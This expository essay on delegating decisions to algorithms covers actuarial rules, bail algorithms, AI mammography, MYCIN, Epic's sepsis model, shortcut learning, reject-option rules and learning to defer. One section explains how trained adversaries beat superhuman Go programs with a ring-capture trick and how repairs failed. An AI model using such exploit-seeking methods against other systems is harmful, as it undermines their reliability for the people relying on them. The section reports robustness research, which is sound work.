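A rule can beat an expert and still be unreliable. Even a correlation of 0.48 accounts for only 23 per cent of the variation in professors' ratings. A dean dismissed the advantage of such a formula over his committee by saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that predicting some of the variation is better than predicting less, and that the dean was assuming something else could predict the rest. The future careers of 20-year-olds may be hard to predict. Dawes was right about the choice between the formula and the committee, but the dean's remark is a fair warning against treating either ranking as precise.

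### Broken legs and overrides

Meehl himself gave the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. A broken-leg case is one in which the rule omits a rare but decisive fact. No list of facts can include everything that might matter, so such cases will arise with every actuarial rule.

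Letting an expert override the rule can help with exceptions, but experts tend to see too many of them. Suppose a rule that predicts yes or no is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert overrides it in ten. If those ten are typical, the overrides add eight errors and correct two, so accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 74. To break even, the expert must pick cases in which the rule is wrong half the time, although it is wrong only a fifth of the time overall. Such cases are harder to find when the rule is more accurate.

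A plaster cast meets that standard easily, but an impression that an applicant seemed sincere probably does not. In 1984 Leli and Filskov tested clinicians on diagnosing brain damage. A formula was right in 83 per cent of new cases. The clinicians were more accurate when they saw the formula's answers, but they would have done better by accepting all of them.

Overrides in ordinary work have similar results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skill service jobs and let managers overrule the test's recommendation. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. In one large American city, judges see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. About nine in ten judges do worse when they override it than the algorithm would at the same release rate. The remaining tenth do better, so some judges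 evidently use information that the algorithm lacks. A ban on overrides would lose their contribution, and an employer or court can identify such people only by recording overrides and their results.

Dawes also pointed out that when places are limited, a department that admits someone with a low score because of a special talent turns away someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that no one looked for. Rules also lose support because their mistakes are easy to see. A hospital in Michigan stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no one had shown that any clinician made fewer.

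### When expert intuition deserves trust

Some experts are very good at judgements they cannot explain. Klein had spent much of his career studying such experts, while Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition failed. They expected to disagree when they wrote their 2009 paper together, but found that they mostly agreed.

Klein's examples included fire commanders, who have no time to compare options. They usually thought of one plan, imagined how it would work in the building in front of them, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. Nurses in a neonatal unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not describe how. By asking them about particular babies, researchers identified a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

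Kahneman's formative experience was assessing candidates for officer training when he was a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He felt that he understood each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this feeling the illusion of validity.

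Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for recognisable signs to predict what will happen, and the person has had a good chance to learn those signs through practice and feedback. Fire commanders can meet both conditions, because fires follow physical regularities and commanders soon see whether a plan worked. Interviewers trying to predict an officer's later performance are in a worse position, because it depends on much that they cannot observe and the results arrive long afterwards, if at all. People can feel equally sure in both situations, so an expert's confidence is not a reliable guide.

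Feedback can also mislead. Dawes borrows the example of a waiter who decides that certain customers will tip badly and serves them carelessly. When they tip badly, he takes this as proof that he can judge people. An admissions officer may similarly take a student's success as proof of good judgment, when it is partly due to the teaching that followed admission.

The same conditions are a good guide to where engineers can build a specialist model. In a regular environment, patterns in past cases are likely to hold in new ones. Feedback supplies the correct answers needed to train and test the model. A model can learn from thousands of cases whose outcomes no single expert ever hears about, so it can pick up patterns too weak for a person to notice.

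But a model also needs recorded facts. The nurses' skill met both conditions, yet a model trained on the babies' charts would have missed any sign that nobody wrote down. The evidence in favour of formulas therefore covers decisions that people make repeatedly, with a defined outcome and recorded inputs. A company deciding whether to merge with its main rival makes that decision once, and its directors may not agree on what would count as success. Meehl's studies give no reason to trust either a formula or the directors' intuition in that case.

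### Bail decisions in New York

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. Courts make this decision millions of times a year, and it depends on predicting what the defendant will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York cases, using the current charge and the defendant's record and age. The algorithm mainly predicted whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, because that was the risk New York law required judges to consider.

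It is difficult to compare the algorithm fairly with the judges because when it recommends releasing someone a judge jailed, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Graduate admissions have the same problem, since professors never rate the applicants a department rejects. The missing outcomes may be particularly misleading in court, where a man jailed because he threatened a witness in the courtroom may be more dangerous than a released man whose file looks the same.

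Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who saw similar defendants because chance largely determined which judge heard a case. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those miss court. Strict judges release 80 of every 100, and 14 of those miss court. The researchers take the 90 defendants released by the lenient judges and have the algorithm choose the ten riskiest to jail instead. If seven of those ten had missed court, only 11 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 14 of the 80 released by strict judges. Everyone in this comparison was actually released, so the researchers know who missed court.

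With the real data, the algorithm again chose better than the stricter judges. But this method can only test which additional defendants to jail, not whether to release people whom even lenient judges jailed. To estimate the effect of using the algorithm for all decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. In one such simulation, the algorithm cut crime (here mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges, although the researchers tested how far the gains would shrink if jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

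The judges made their largest mistakes with the highest-risk defendants. They released almost half of those whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear. In a 2017 working paper of the same name, Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions, and concluded that the judges were treating noise as signal. Goldberg found the same inconsistency in his clinicians. Greater accuracy does not settle whether a prediction should decide anyone's liberty.

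### Breast-cancer screening in Sweden

The bail results are simulations, since no court handed its decisions to the algorithm. Medicine has stronger evidence from a randomised trial. In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read in one of two ways. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University, a specialist AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

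*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) summarises the early results. In the AI-supported group, reading work was 44 per cent lower and screening found 29 per cent more cancers. Finding more cancers does not necessarily benefit women, because some tumours grow too slowly ever to harm them. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last. These include tumours that the radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on interval cancers.

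| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women, approximately | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, which is 338 out of 420 for the AI-supported group. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. AI-supported screening therefore found more cancers with no higher rate of false alarms.

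The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading led to noticeably more interval cancers, and it did not. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further and reports a 12 per cent reduction in later diagnoses. That figure comes from a difference of 11 women, and chance alone would often produce a gap of that size between two such groups. The increase in sensitivity is better established, but screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have appeared within two years. Some may have been dangerous tumours caught very early, and others may never have needed treatment.

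For a machine, breast screening meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions unusually well. Tumours have recognisable appearances, and biopsies and cancer registries eventually show which women had cancer. A training set can include a woman whose cancer another hospital finds eighteen months later, even though the radiologist who read her scan may never hear about it.

The trial also shows that limited delegation can be useful. The AI system decided how much human attention each mammogram received, but a radiologist still read every one. The trial compared radiologists using the system with radiologists working without it, so it offers no evidence for removing radiologists. The lead author, Jessie Gommers, presents the result in AJMC, a medical journal's news site, as a way to ease radiologists' workloads and perhaps shorten patients' waiting times. The trial used one AI system and one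 type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, so its results may not hold everywhere.

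## How specialist systems fail outside their scope

A specialist system that matches or beats experts on the cases it was built for can fail badly on others, even when the new cases look similar to the user. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called the expert systems of his day "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations. His main example was the medical program MYCIN.

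### MYCIN and the cholera patient

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. It prompted doctors for the patient's symptoms and test results, then applied several hundred if-then rules. One rule covered patients with a bacterial infection of the blood. If the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, MYCIN counted this as evidence of strength 0.7 that the bacteria were Bacteroides.

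These strengths are certainty factors, which run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN multiplied the second factor by the gap between the first and 1, then added the result to the first. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. McCarthy points out that they are not probabilities, so a factor of 0.8 does not mean that MYCIN would be right eight times in ten.

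*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with five Stanford specialists in infectious disease and several less experienced people on ten difficult meningitis cases. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for the five specialists and 62.5 per cent for the best of them. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but it clearly performed at their level. The test stayed within MYCIN's scope because a doctor had picked patients known to have infectious meningitis.

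McCarthy's example takes MYCIN just outside that scope. If a user reports that the patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of McCarthy's lecture, explains that while the antibiotic works, damage to the intestines causes a loss of fluid that is likely to be fatal. Tetracycline was a reasonable choice of antibiotic, but the doctor also needed to know how to keep the patient alive in the meantime. MYCIN couldn't help with that because its rules went straight from facts about the patient to a drug, and it had no way to represent death or predict what a treatment would do.

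McCarthy thought MYCIN worked reasonably well "provided the user has common sense and understands the program's limitations". A doctor would presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. *Common Sense Reasoning* records the discussion after the lecture, in which he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed some too.

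This condition limits who can safely use such a program. Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN could help doctors with little experience of particular infections, but these doctors are less likely to notice when its advice on those infections is incomplete. A doctor with ordinary medical training could notice the omission in the cholera case, but not one involving a fact only specialists know.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

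MYCIN failed on cholera because the case was outside its scope. A model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days, failed more recently in the same way. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals. It gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes.

Researchers often judge such scores by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The table is derived from their figures.

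| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model gave no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

The mismatch is easy to overlook because the Michigan patients were adults in hospital, as Epic intended. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. They had therefore built a model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Hospitals wanted a warning before clinicians recognised it, and Epic's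 figures did not measure how well the model provided one.

A later University of Michigan study of 77,000 adults suggested that the model was partly picking up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* reports an AUC of 0.87 when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they used only those from before the first signs of treatment.

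Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and let hospitals tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version did almost as well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted. But when hospitals set the alert level to catch 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did worst at the two centres that treat the most complicated patients.

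Even the improved AUC depends on which patients researchers include. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall AUC of 0.89 at a Massachusetts hospital group under a common definition of sepsis. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them are fairly easy to rank below someone who is seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Hospitals that want the model for their wards should pay more attention to the lower figure.

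The new version came into use gradually. In August 2025, according to the four-system study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### An X-ray model that recognised the hospital

A learning system can also fail by relying on a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

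Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that ranking every X-ray from there as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one gives an AUC of 0.861, without any examination of the lungs. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the two hospital systems apart, and it identified the source of more than 99.9 per cent of their X-rays correctly. One of its cues was a metal token that staff place on the patient to mark left or right. When the pneumonia network had to rank patients within a single hospital system, where recognising the hospital was no help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

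To test this explanation, the researchers made five new sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every set, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
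| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks that scored best at their own hospitals did worst in Indiana, so someone who saw only the third column would choose the wrong network. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but they fit the explanation.

Developers usually test a trained system on data they set aside beforehand. This shows whether the system has merely memorised its examples, but it cannot expose a shortcut that also works in the data set aside. Collecting all the data at one hospital does not solve the problem. Mount Sinai used one manufacturer's portable scanners on its wards and another's in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Images from one manufacturer's scanners were stored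 with light and dark reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through them by hand.

Models for detecting COVID-19 had the same weakness. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Models trained on data from a single region also did poorly elsewhere.

Some shortcuts predict a diagnosis at every hospital but don't help doctors make it. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network that learned to detect tubes could score well on any hospital's archive, but it would miss new patients in the emergency department, who don't have a tube yet and most need the diagnosis. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness because it used antibiotics as a clue, and they were a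 sign that a doctor had already acted.

### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

In the hospital examples, difficult cases arrived by chance, but an opponent can search for the cases a system handles worst and present them every time.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could obtain the output of KataGo's network for any position, but had no access to the network's internal workings. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateurs could beat the attacker.

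In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker gets KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not defend the ring in time and loses all of it at once. Searching further ahead helps only a little, as KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games when it examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned to use the trick without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman programs.

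We can learn little about this kind of weakness from a program's record against ordinary opponents. A program that makes a disastrous mistake in one position in a million will hardly ever lose for that reason in normal play, but an opponent who can steer the game to that position will win every time. A bank's fraud detector has the same problem, because criminals can keep trying until something gets through. The problem matters less for a sepsis model, because bacteria don't search for cases the model will miss.

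Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs by training new attackers against the repaired programs.

| Repair | Result against new attackers |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added positions from known attacks to its training | The December 2023 version lost 91% of games to a new kind of attack, and the May 2024 version lost 56% to another ring attack |
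| Researchers alternated between training attackers and retraining the defender, for nine rounds | The final defender lost 81% of games to an attacker that needed less than 5% as much computing power to train |
| Researchers built a Go program on a different type of neural network | It also lost to ring attacks |

The first two repairs worked against the attacks they were designed for. After nine rounds, for example, the defender could beat all the earlier attackers it had trained against. But new attackers beat it with rings of a slightly different size or shape, or with different stones inside. The programs had learned to handle particular rings, whereas people find all these versions about equally easy to defend against and seem to learn a general lesson about rings.

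Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. A copy has the same blind spot, so it is unlikely to exploit it. The repairs did make attacks harder. The 81 per cent loss rate came from games where the defender searched relatively little, and more search made the program much harder to beat. KataGo versions later than May 2024 may also be better defended. But the tests show how hard it is to remove a known weakness, even in a game with fixed rules where the program is far stronger than any human.

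### Why there is often no warning

MYCIN did reply "unrecognized response" as a warning when a user typed the name of a bacterium that was not on its list. It gave no warning about cholera because the cholera bacterium was on the list. A program can easily check whether a name is on a list, but MYCIN could not check whether the patient needed more than an antibiotic.

Neural networks that classify images have a related problem. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs has to divide 100 per cent between "cat" and "dog", even if the picture shows a lorry. Its confidence measures how much higher it scores one answer than the other, and that difference can be very large even when the picture is unfamiliar.

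A simplified X-ray model shows how a specialist system can fail outside its scope. Suppose the model measures the cloudiness of a lung, and the measurements in its training data ran from 1 to 5, with pneumonia more common above 3. It calculates the probability of pneumonia as 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = 2 × (measurement − 3), so a lung that measures 4 gets 88 per cent. Now the hospital buys a scanner that makes every image cloudier, and a healthy lung measures 8. The training data contained no measurement that high, but the model gives a probability of 99.995 per cent, because the formula keeps raising the probability as the measurement increases, even beyond the range of the training data.

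A system can also be poorly calibrated at a new hospital. When Zech and colleagues tested the network trained at Mount Sinai on NIH patients, a ten-percentage-point increase in predicted risk corresponded to an increase of only about half a point in the actual pneumonia rate. The network trained at the NIH had the opposite fault at Mount Sinai, where it greatly understated differences in risk.

Some scores are not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 from Epic's second model does not mean a 60 per cent risk of sepsis. In the four-system study, the threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A nurse who learned at Emory not to worry about a score of 20 would miss many patients with sepsis if she did the same at Michigan.

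### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Since confidence is a poor guide, engineers have tried to build separate checks for unfamiliar cases. One approach measures how far a new case is from the training examples and flags it if the distance is large. Another trains several networks and flags cases where they give different answers. Different answers can show that the training data did not determine the answer, but networks trained on the same data may learn the same shortcut and all give the same wrong answer.

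Distance from the training data is hard to use as a check because the largest differences between cases may not be the ones that matter. Zech and colleagues found that the hospital system accounted for more of the variation between X-rays than pneumonia did. A distance check might therefore flag a harmless change of scanner and miss an unusual lung. Their network for recognising hospitals identified 95.6 per cent of the Indiana X-rays, but it had trained on examples from Indiana. Recognising that an X-ray comes from a hospital missing from the training data is harder.

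A system can also get unfamiliar cases right. A pneumonia network trained only on X-rays from the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 there, 0.725 in Indiana and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The drop in Indiana was small enough to be due to chance. A check that flagged every Indiana X-ray as coming from somewhere new would be correct, but it would withhold answers about as good as the network's usual ones.

False alarms are also a problem when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose ten X-rays in every thousand are outside a system's scope, and a check catches nine of them but also flags 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 59 X-rays, of which only nine are outside the scope. Staff who find that most flags are mistaken may start to ignore them, as with the sepsis alerts.

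These checks are little use when a dangerous case looks ordinary. For example, an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a chest tube may closely resemble many X-rays in the training data. Quoting one detection rate for a method is therefore misleading, because the rate depends on how the new cases differ from the old ones.

### Stating the scope and stopping outside it

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by specifying the conditions in which a system may operate and making it stop in any others. Makers of driverless cars call these conditions the operational design domain, which can include the area, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. For example, a driverless taxi might operate only on mapped streets in one city and not in snow.

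The car can then check its position against a map and measure rain or fog with its sensors, instead of judging whether each scene resembles its training data. But unlike a diagnostic program, which can decline to answer, a car that meets sudden fog at speed has to slow down, find somewhere to pull over and avoid the traffic behind it. Its makers therefore have to design a safe way to stop and test it, including in conditions slightly outside the domain.

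A system's stated domain also affects how to read its safety figures. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in good weather and eight in snow, and drive a tenth of their miles in snow. Their average is 2.6. A driverless taxi that operates only in good weather and has 2.2 crashes per million miles is less safe than human drivers in the same conditions, even though its crash rate is below their average. A fair comparison uses human driving on similar roads in similar weather. The result still applies only inside the domain, so a company that expands to a new city or starts operating in snow needs new evidence.

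When a specialist system's output is ignored outside its domain, it misses some cases, and studies of Epic's sepsis model have measured how many. The second version of the model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Epic recommends that hospitals disregard these scores, which is a sensible rule and easy to check. But Wong, Currey and colleagues found that between 9.8 and 30.1 per cent of sepsis patients, depending on the health system, met the criteria for sepsis before they had a usable score, with the highest figure at Michigan. The study left these patients out when it set the alert level to catch 60 per cent of cases, so at Michigan the model caught only about 42 per cent of all sepsis patients. Many of those left out were already ill when they arrived, and no model could have given much warning. Still, a hospital that relied on the 60 per cent figure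 would overestimate how many patients the alerts covered.

A stated scope works best when the makers know where the system fails and can describe it in terms that a machine or user can check. They cannot exclude a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Every position in KataGo's defeats was legal, for example, so restricting it to legal Go would not have prevented them. Developers have to look for such weaknesses by training attackers, as Wang and colleagues did, or by testing on data from new sources. Zech and colleagues recommend testing on X-rays from varied hospitals that supplied no training data.

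## Calculating whether to delegate

A system that fails on some cases may still be worth using, because the person who would otherwise decide also makes mistakes and usually costs more. An organisation can let the machine decide most cases and refer the rest to a person, using a short calculation to choose which ones to refer.

### Chow's rule

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the calculation to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1957 and developed it further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, a machine should refer a case for review when the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of the review. The expected cost of answering is the chance that the machine is wrong multiplied by the cost of an error.

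Suppose a firm uses a program to decide which invoices to pay. A wrong decision costs £1,000, and an accountant who never makes mistakes can review an invoice for £50. If the program has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong about an invoice, leaving the decision to it costs £30 on average, so a review isn't worth the money. At 10 per cent, the average cost is £100, so a review is worth it. The two costs are equal when the chance of error is 50/1,000, or 5 per cent, so the program should refer an invoice to the accountant when its chance of error is higher than that.

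If the accountant is wrong 3 per cent of the time, each referral costs £50 for the review plus an average of £30 for their errors, so the threshold rises to 80/1,000, or 8 per cent.

The rule does not always require a precise probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question where a review costs a fifth as much as an error. The machine should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 80 per cent, answer no if it is below 20 per cent, and refer the question for review otherwise. A probability of 88 per cent therefore leads to the same answer as one of 96 per cent.

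Those thresholds are symmetrical because both kinds of error cost the same, which isn't true in cancer screening. Suppose a missed tumour costs £10,000, a needless recall costs £200 and a review that is always correct costs £50. If a scan has a 2 per cent chance of showing cancer, clearing the patient costs £200 on average and recalling her costs £196. Review costs less than either, so the machine should refer the scan even though it is very probably clear. The machine should clear a patient by itself only when the chance of cancer is below 0.5 per cent, and recall her by itself only when it is above 75 per cent.

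Many people would refuse to measure the harm of a missed tumour in the same units as a radiologist's time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) considers two ways to avoid this comparison. A hospital can set a maximum error rate for the cases the machine decides, and refer as few cases as possible to radiologists within that limit. Or it can fix the share of cases the machine must decide, and minimise the error rate on them. The second approach suits an organisation whose reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases, a situation that *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) also studies.

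Franc and colleagues proved that the best policy has the same form in all these versions. The machine keeps the cases where its expected loss is below some threshold and refers those above it. It may choose at random among cases exactly on the threshold. If the firm's accountants can review 100 invoices in every 1,000, they should get the 100 on which the program is most likely to be wrong, assuming they are equally good at reviewing all the invoices. If some invoices are too smudged for anyone to read, the firm should instead send the accountants those on which their chance of error is furthest below the program's.

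### Splitting a thousand cases

A machine and a person together can make fewer errors than either would alone. Of the firm's next 1,000 invoices, 900 are ordinary and 100 are unusual, perhaps because they come from new suppliers abroad. The program is wrong on 2 per cent of the ordinary invoices and 30 per cent of the unusual ones. The accountant is wrong on 5 per cent of the ordinary ones, because checking them is dull, and 10 per cent of the unusual ones. An error still costs £1,000 and a review £50.

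| Who decides | Errors on ordinary invoices | Errors on unusual invoices | Total errors | Cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 18 | 30 | 48 | £48,000 |
| Accountant alone | 45 | 10 | 55 | £105,000 |
| Program, with every unusual invoice referred | 18 | 10 | 28 | £33,000 |
| Program, with half the unusual invoices referred | 18 | 20 | 38 | £40,500 |

A firm that compared only the first two rows would let the program decide everything and make 48 errors. Perfect referral would cut that to 28. If the firm can spot only half the unusual invoices, it gets half that reduction.

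The last row assumes the firm never refers an ordinary invoice by mistake. If its check also flags a tenth of the ordinary invoices, the accountant reviews another 90. This costs £4,500 and adds about three errors, since the accountant is worse at ordinary invoices than the program. The total comes to £47,700, almost as much as using the program alone. So the value of referral depends heavily on how well the firm can tell the two kinds of invoice apart.

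### Training a system to defer

A machine can learn which cases to refer to a human expert by training on records of how well the expert did. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces it to research on abstention, in which the penalty for declining to answer was constant. Madras and colleagues introduced the first learning-to-defer method in 2018 by making the penalty depend on the expert's actual decisions.

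Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a training method that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, leads to the best possible referrals. Each training example consists of a case, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The system treats "defer" as an extra answer alongside the ordinary ones. It divides 100 per cent among all of them and chooses the one with the largest share. Training minimises this penalty, averaged over the examples:

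penalty = −log(share for the correct answer) − e × log(share for "defer")

Here e is 1 if the expert got that case right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the system for giving the correct answer a large share. The second rewards it for giving "defer" a large share, but only on cases the expert got right.

In a hypothetical group of invoices that look the same to the program, the firm should pay 70 per cent, and the accountant judges 90 per cent correctly. The average penalty is lowest when the program gives "pay", "reject" and "defer" shares in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9. Dividing by the total of 1.9 gives 37, 16 and 47 per cent, so the program defers. If the accountant were right only 60 per cent of the time, the total would be 1.6, "pay" would have 44 per cent and "defer" 38, and the program would pay the invoice. In general, the program defers when the expert is more likely to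 be right than its own best answer. This is Chow's rule with a fallible reviewer and no charge for review. Mozannar and Sontag note that developers can add a charge for each review.

The accountant may do better on invoices that the program can't tell apart, because she has information it lacks, such as a supplier's phone call confirming the amount. With no record of the call, the program learns only that she tends to be right about invoices of this kind.

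A simpler approach is to train the program to be as accurate as possible, separately estimate how often the expert is right, and refer a case when the expert is more likely to be right than the program. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the program is too simple to do everything well. Suppose the firm has 600 domestic invoices, which the accountant always gets right, and 400 foreign ones, of which she gets 70 per cent right. Developers can build a program that gets 80 per cent of both kinds right, or one that gets 95 per cent of the foreign invoices right but only half the domestic ones.

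| | Errors if the program decides everything | Errors if the accountant decides domestic invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Program with even ability | 200 | 80 |
| Program specialised in foreign invoices | 320 | 20 |

Developers who judged the programs by accuracy alone would choose the first, and the firm would make four times as many errors as necessary. A specialist program can therefore be more useful alongside an expert even if it would be worse as a replacement. Training the program and the referral step together lets the program specialize in the cases where the expert is weak.

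Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays. The X-ray experts were simulated, so that experiment is weak evidence of how the method would work with radiologists. The method also needs a record of the expert's decisions, which can go out of date. If the accountant gets worse at handling foreign invoices because the program now handles most of them, the program may keep referring cases to her that she no longer gets right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose skill changes over time.

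### Total trust

Referral means deciding who should handle each case after looking at it. People often have to delegate before they know what the cases will be, as when an owner leaves a manager in charge of a shop for a month. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it is rational to delegate to an AI system in this way. Their answer depends on how accurate the delegate's beliefs are, how closely its values match the delegator's, and its reach, which is the range of actions and problems open to it.

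The calculation begins with a delegate that has the same values and reach as the delegator, so that only their beliefs differ. The most demanding question is when a delegator should be willing to hand over every possible decision. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) compare this to giving someone power of attorney, and prove that it is rational only under a condition they call total trust.

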